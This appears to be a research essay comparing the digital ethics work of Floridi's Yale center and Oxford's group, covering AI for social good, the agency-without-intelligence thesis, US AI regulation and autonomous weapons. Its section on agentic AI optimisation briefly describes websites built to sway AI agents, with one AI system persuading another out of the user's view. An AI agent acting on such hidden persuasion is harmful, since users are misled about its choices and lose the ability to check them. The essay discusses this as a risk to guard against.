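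Antitrust strengthens a state's sovereignty indirectly. If a court breaks up a dominant company, some of the company's power goes to competitors, and the state may control no more data or infrastructure than before, but it has proved that it can set the rules.

The case for continuity is weaker here than in health, because the material and the method changed even though the subject and the central concept carried over. Both articles are about how public authorities can keep control of a digital world that private companies largely built, but the first is about European policy and the second is a history of American law.

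### Socially beneficial AI

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, wanted to know what makes an AI project socially good and how other people could repeat its success. The other two authors were Thomas King and Taddeo, and the paper lists the DELab and the Alan Turing Institute as affiliations. Using 27 projects as examples, they identified seven factors:

- **Falsifiability and incremental deployment:** developers should make claims that tests could prove wrong, and introduce the system in small steps.
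- **Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors:** people should not be able to get the result they want by gaming the data.
- **Receiver-contextualised intervention:** the system should interrupt or advise people in ways that suit them and leave them a choice.
- **Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes:** explanations should suit the person who gets them, and the system's aim should be clear.
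- **Privacy protection and data subject consent:** developers should respect the wishes of the people whose data they use.
- **Situational fairness:** the system should not repeat old biases by relying on data that are irrelevant to the decision.
- **Human-friendly semanticisation:** AI should not take over people's ability to decide what things mean to them.

Other researchers soon used the list. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, a paper on care robots for older people, uses the factors to turn general principles into design requirements. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* adds that the seven factors depend on one another and have no order of importance. A designer therefore has no ready answer when two of them conflict, for example when a fuller explanation would reveal someone else's private data. The 27 projects illustrate the factors,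 but examples alone cannot show that a project needs all seven to succeed.

*Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) starts from conflicts of this kind. All three authors came from the Oxford lab, where Watson and Mökander had each co-edited a yearbook. By 2024 Watson was at King's College London and Floridi was at Yale and Bologna. Mökander listed affiliations with Princeton, Oxford's OII and Yale's DEC.

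They studied the debate about AI itself, including academic work, journalism, policy drafts and statements by business leaders. They describe two extreme positions. "Sociotechnical dogmatism" holds that better technology will solve society's problems, and that slowing it down does harm. "Sociotechnical scepticism" stresses the damage technology does and its inability to fix political problems. Milder sceptics doubt that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, or that technology matters much to progress. The strongest sceptics doubt that there are any objective facts or values to judge by. The authors object that this leaves such sceptics no grounds for recommending one policy over another.

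The proposed alternative, sociotechnical pragmatism, judges each AI system by what it does in a particular setting. It draws on the American philosophers Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, who tested ideas by their practical consequences. Under this approach, policymakers should first say which problem they want to solve, because "AI" covers too many techniques to support or oppose as a whole. They should then compare a system with what it would replace, often a bureaucracy with its own biases. They should also state the trade-offs openly, encourage useful systems while limiting their risks, and require documentation and audits so that outsiders can check developers' claims.

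A simple case shows why trade-offs are hard to avoid. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and that 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A perfect predictor approves everyone who would repay and no one else, whichever group they belong to, but the approval rates are unequal. To equalize them by approving 50 from each group, the bank must turn down 10 people who would repay and lend to 10 who would not, which lowers its accuracy from 100% to 90%.

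Both policies are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. A policy with 80% accuracy and unequal approval rates would be off the frontier, and the bank would have no reason to choose it. Mathematics can rule out options like this one. Watson and colleagues want the people affected to have a say in choosing among the rest, but they don't specify how.

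Some critics reply that putting a social problem into numbers hides political choices, such as whose behaviour counts as acceptable. The authors answer that expert judgement, the usual alternative, is also open to bias and even fraud. This is a good answer where someone has to make the decision anyway, as with loans, but it is less convincing where the dispute is about whether an institution should be sorting people at all. The authors call opposition to AI "on principle" nonsensical in pragmatist terms, although they accept that people should oppose unethical uses. A society might still have good practical reasons to ban a use in advance, for instance if it expects that nobody could supervise it properly.

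Floridi is the only author the two papers share, and their methods differ more than their ideas. The Oxford authors used examples of projects, while the later authors interpreted a debate. The 2020 paper called for explanations that suit their receiver, and the later paper returns to this idea in discussing medical AI, where a doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same diagnosis. Watson and colleagues tie this point to levels of abstraction. They are also ready to redesign systems as evidence comes in, which resembles the earlier advice to introduce systems in small steps. The later position is not only Yale's, since Watson (2025) argued for it to a wider public from King's College London in *AI Pragmatism*.

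## What changed after 2023 at Yale and at Oxford

Floridi's most general claim at Yale has been that AI is a new kind of agency that succeeds without intelligence. His latest book, *La differenza fondamentale*, is about this idea, but he first published the argument while at Oxford.

### AI as agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023) set out the thesis in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, an editorial published in March, a little over three months after ChatGPT's release and four months before his move. He listed Oxford and Bologna as his affiliations and thanked Taddeo, Hine and Claudio Novelli for comments on a draft.

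Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text by working statistically on the form of their training texts, not on the meaning, yet people often can't tell the results from human writing. Floridi concluded from this that success at a task no longer requires any understanding of it. He still called the systems agents because they can learn to do better. He contrasted them with a sea wave, which also affects the world but can't learn to do so better.

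This idea of an agent is almost twenty years older than the editorial. In 2004 Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions, which *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises. An agent affects and is affected by its surroundings, works without direct outside control, and changes its behaviour based on experience. A chess program that improves by playing meets all three, and the conditions do not include beliefs or intentions. Calling something without a mind of its own an agent is not unusual. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) points out that the law has long treated corporations that way.

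In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé try to show more exactly what the systems lack. They take up the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning if only other symbols define them. Someone who knew no Chinese could look up words in a Chinese dictionary forever without learning what any of them meant. Taddeo and Floridi had written about this problem in 2005 and 2007.

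The paper compares two ways a well-informed person can answer a question. Consulting reliable texts leads to one set of conclusions, H, and interpreting a chatbot's answer leads to another, A. The chatbot's answer is sound if every conclusion in A is also in H (A ⊆ H), and any extra conclusion is a hallucination. A sound answer can still be false, because a chatbot that repeats an error found in every reliable text is not hallucinating.

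Ambiguous questions are a stricter test. If two people ask for the capital of Georgia, one meaning the country and the other the American state, "Tbilisi" is sound for the first and a hallucination for the second. An answer is safe only if both would read it correctly, as they would if it named both cities and explained the difference. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. The models use texts written by people who have already connected words to the world through experience.

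The strongest evidence against the thesis is what AI can now do. In 2023 Floridi could still point out that ChatGPT failed to correctly name "Laura's mother's only daughter" and that models struggled with simple arithmetic. In a September 2026 interview with ISSNAF, he listed "advanced maths" among the things that AI does without understanding. Over the next two months, AI systems proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. No training text contained those proofs, so the systems must have done more than rearrange what people had already worked out.

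New proofs are also a problem for the formal account. If H includes only what people can find in existing texts, a correct proof of an open conjecture counts as a hallucination. The proof counts as sound if H is expanded to everything an ideal reasoner could derive from those texts, but H then goes far beyond anything a real person has concluded. The symbols may still get their meaning from people, but new proofs make it harder to say that the system merely borrows its competence.

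Some researchers therefore take a middle position, in which Floridi is right that AI does not understand things as people do but wrong that it understands nothing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains", shown by multistep reasoning and by generalising to new cases. It also says they lack the body, continuous learning and stable inner state that human understanding would need.

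In his interview with ISSNAF, given before the autumn's proofs, he had already argued that performance does not show understanding. His phone, he says, plays chess far better than he does but has "the understanding of my grandmother's coffee pot". The comparison works for chess, which is a single narrow skill, but is less convincing for a system that translates, diagnoses and proves theorems, because the ability to carry ideas from one subject to another is much of what people mean by understanding. If no performance could count as evidence, the thesis is a definition of intelligence rather than a discovery about AI. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise shows that whether these systems are judged to understand depends on which account of understanding one starts from.

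Others also question the word "agency". Van Lier, a philosopher at Konstanz, responded to the editorial in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*. Van Lier disputes that such systems lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents, because in the stricter philosophical sense some things must be "up to" an agent.

Floridi's practical conclusion is easier to defend than the thesis itself. He told ISSNAF that a system without understanding cannot answer for what it does, so responsibility stays with the people who designed, bought and deployed it. They would still be responsible if the system had some understanding. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program has chosen to rely on it, whether or not the program understands anything. According to Moritz College of Law's announcement of his March 2026 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*,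 lawmakers should ask what kind of agents these systems are and leave aside whether they "really" think.

### Adapting the web to AI agents

If AI has no intelligence, its success needs another explanation, and Floridi's is that people adapt the environment to it. Robots work well in a warehouse, for example, because engineers build the warehouse around them. *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2020) had already listed this gradual adaptation as one of five trends to watch.

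*Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)* (Floridi, Buttaboni and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to websites. Companies have long used search engine optimisation to help people find their pages. AAIO would help AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, read a site and act on it. All seven authors worked at Yale's DEC, and none listed an Oxford affiliation.

An agent booking a flight on an ordinary web page may have to pick the price out of thousands of pieces of code. An airline could instead label the price, date and number of seats in a standard format, and offer an interface that lets the agent book directly. It could also publish a plain-text guide to the site in a file called LLMs.txt. The airline and the bank would then need to check that the passenger had authorised the agent to pay. The authors expect better sites to make agents more useful, and more agents to give owners a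 reason to improve their sites.

They support this with other researchers' experiments. In one, a model trained specifically to use software interfaces called them more accurately than GPT-4, then a leading general model. Such results show that good documentation helps agents, but the paper doesn't compare a site before and after AAIO. AAIO may also become less necessary as agents get better at using pages made for people. That would count against the larger thesis too, since the improvement would come from the AI and not from its surroundings.

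The paper's account of the risks is more original than its technical advice. Search engine users can compare several results, but an agent may return one confident recommendation or act on it without asking. A hotel could design its site to attract agents without offering a better room, much as spammers now write pages for search engines. If AI also wrote the hotel's pages, one AI system would be persuading another, and the guest might never learn why the agent chose that hotel. The paper argues that users should be able to challenge and overrule an agent's choice. It also expresses the hope that competition will favour agents that explain themselves, but this is doubtful if users can't see what the agent left out.

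### From comparing countries to American regulation

Floridi was interested in American AI policy before the DEC existed. Baldinelli (2026), in *AI Regulation in the Biden Trump Eras*, cites an article by Cath, Taddeo, Floridi and two colleagues that compared American, European and British plans for AI in three official reports from October 2016. The article found that none of the reports offered a long-term political vision.

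*The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (2021), by Roberts and colleagues at Oxford, studied China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, including the plan's role in international competition, economic growth and the government of society. It used Chinese policy documents and debates to examine how the state wanted to use AI and which ethical limits it might accept. A second 2021 article compared the kinds of society the EU and the United States wanted AI to help create, how far each had got, and considered which vision was ethically better. It argued that both had work to do, especially the United States.

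*Two Futures of AI Regulation under the Trump Administration* (2025) compares two ways the United States might regulate AI. Novelli, Akriti Gaur and Floridi wrote it after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the Yale Digital Ethics Center announced it in April 2025. Either the states regulate AI with little federal oversight, or Congress passes a law that overrides theirs. State laws let legislators try different rules but may leave a company with many sets to follow, while a single federal law would be simpler but could leave people with less protection. Novelli, Gaur and Floridi expect that even a government opposed to regulation may need some federal rules.

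The Oxford articles compared national strategies and judged their aims. The Yale article is about who has the power to regulate within one country, so constitutional law matters much more. According to LawAI, the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove a temporary pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. Hendrix (2025) reported in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* that Trump signed an executive order in December of that year to limit state regulation. The Yale article had described the two possible outcomes well, but neither had clearly prevailed by the end of the year.

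The international comparisons continued. In *Winning the AI Race?*, Hine and Floridi (2025) analysed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. They found that it mostly continued earlier American efforts to stay ahead of China but added culture-war elements, such as a demand for "ideologically neutral" AI. They doubted that the two countries could separate their AI industries, because each depends on the other's supply chain for rare earths and semiconductors. They argued that this dependence may leave room for cooperation.

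The DEC also took its work on regulation to state politicians. In a post of 8 May 2025, it described a recent conference where lawmakers and experts discussed how states could regulate AI without holding back innovation. The center cited more than 700 AI bills in 2024 and the lack of a federal framework as the reason for the meeting. The post does not list the participants or mention any resulting bill, recommendation or agreement. The conference shows that the center can bring legislators together, but it has had no documented effect on any law.

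### Neural interfaces and biocomputing

The Yale Daily News reported that the DEC was already studying the ethics and law of chips for neural interfaces, which connect the brain to a computer, in its first term. The papers the DEC announced in the first half of 2025 include none on that project, but they do include Sirbu and Floridi's GELSI analysis of biocomputing, or computing with biological materials.

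In 1994 the American computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA to find a route through seven points that visited each of them exactly once. He made short strands of DNA to stand for the points and the links between them, and mixed them in a test tube. The strands joined up into a huge number of possible routes at the same time. Adleman then used chemistry to discard every route that had the wrong length or missed a point, which left the answer. The joining was fast, but the whole experiment took about a week in the laboratory.

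Ordinary computing law is a poor fit for computers made from biological material. A regulator has to decide whether such a machine is a computer, a biological product or both, and a laboratory that uses human cells has to establish what the donor agreed to. Some researchers compute with living nerve cells rather than DNA, which raises the moral question of whether the cells could ever come to feel anything.

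### Taddeo's research on defence

At Oxford, Taddeo's group on Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies studies autonomous weapons, cyber conflict and surveillance. She had worked on conflict for more than a decade before the group took that name. Her article *Information Warfare* came out in 2012, and in 2014 she and Floridi edited a book on the ethics of the subject. Writing in *Nature* in 2018, they called for international rules on cyber operations because they feared AI would make attacks faster and harder to contain. A state whose defences strike back automatically could escalate a conflict before any official has looked at it.

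Her book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) covers this whole range. One problem with surveillance is intrusion. Software that scans millions of messages may invade people's privacy even if no officer reads them, though an intelligence agency may argue otherwise. People who know about the scanning may become careful about what they write, and the software selects whose messages an officer will read next.

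The book's argument about autonomous weapons builds on an article that Taddeo wrote with Alexander Blanchard in 2022. The argument begins with what philosophers call the responsibility gap. Suppose a weapon that picks its own targets kills a group of farmers. The commander did not intend the deaths, the programmer could not foresee them, and blaming the machine makes no sense, so it may seem that nobody is responsible.

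Taddeo and Blanchard think people can close the gap, but only if they accept what the two call meaningful moral responsibility. It must be fair to hold the person responsible, and the person must accept blame as a judgement on their own character. Since nobody can fully predict what the weapon will do, whoever accepts this responsibility makes a "moral gambit". They hope the weapon will behave as expected and agree in advance to answer for it if it does not. Taddeo and Blanchard consider this gambit acceptable for non-lethal weapons, such as one that disables a vehicle's engine, but not for lethal ones, because they put somebody else's life at stake.

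A critic could reply that commanders already take chances with people's lives, since shells miss and frightened soldiers shoot the wrong people. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the artillery it replaced, more civilians would die if it were banned.

Each example has an answer. Soldiers can bear responsibility for their own actions. An army can test-fire a type of shell a thousand times to learn how often it lands far from its target, so a commander knows roughly what risk he is taking, whereas a learning system may fail in a new town in ways that no test revealed. But this second answer holds only while engineers can't measure the learning weapon's errors as reliably as a shell's. If they could, the case against these lethal weapons would need another basis, such as the view that only a person should decide to kill.

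Taddeo and Blanchard's work on weapons and Floridi's thesis about AI both draw on Floridi and Sanders's 2004 account of artificial agents. Following that account, Taddeo and Blanchard define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can pursue a goal in changing surroundings without another agent's intervention. The two lines of work differ on responsibility. Floridi holds that it always stays with people, and Taddeo and Blanchard add that accepting responsibility does not make every use of a weapon permissible.

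### Why the emphasis changed

The agency thesis did not originate with the move to Yale, since Floridi published it while he was at Oxford. He was responding directly to ChatGPT, so generative AI is the best explanation. It continued to shape his interests. In a February 2025 talk he discussed the future of human-made content, and afterwards he called content production "probably the biggest change" AI would bring, according to The Dartmouth's *Yale ethicist warns that AI-generated content threatens human creation* (2025). AAIO also depended on new technology, because few website owners had a reason to design for AI agents before language models could use a browser. New staff may have helped with the technical side, since co-author Tyler Schroder came from Yale's computer science department.

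The turn to American regulation probably had two causes. New policy explains the timing, because the center announced *Two Futures* less than three months after Trump revoked the Biden order. The move to the United States better explains the conference, since an American university can more easily bring state lawmakers together. The interest in US policy predates both and goes back to the comparison of the 2016 reports. Staff mattered too, though some were old colleagues. Novelli, the first author of *Two Futures*, had been at Bologna's CEDE, and by 2025 he gave Yale as his affiliation.

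For biocomputing, new staff are the most likely explanation, although there is little evidence. Sirbu was at the center in its first term and is the paper's first author, but Floridi could have suggested the topic.

Of the thirteen new papers the center publicised between January and July 2025, four clearly depend on recent generative AI and two are about American law or regulation. The four cover AAIO, writing fiction with AI, European open-source models, and a licence for models trained on open-source code. The other seven papers cover such subjects as health, public administration and virtual reality, several of which the DELab had studied. Josh Cowls, an editor of the lab's yearbook, co-wrote the paper on virtual reality.

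Oxford's emphasis on defence reflects Taddeo's interest in the subject, which predates the DELab. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded her work with Blanchard through a fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute before Floridi left. The war in Ukraine and the spread of military AI gave governments more reason to want such research, though they may not have prompted any particular paper. Floridi's departure may also have made the emphasis look stronger. Once his papers on health, policy and language models carried a Yale address, defence made up a larger share of the work published under Oxford's name, even if Taddeo's own research had hardly changed direction.
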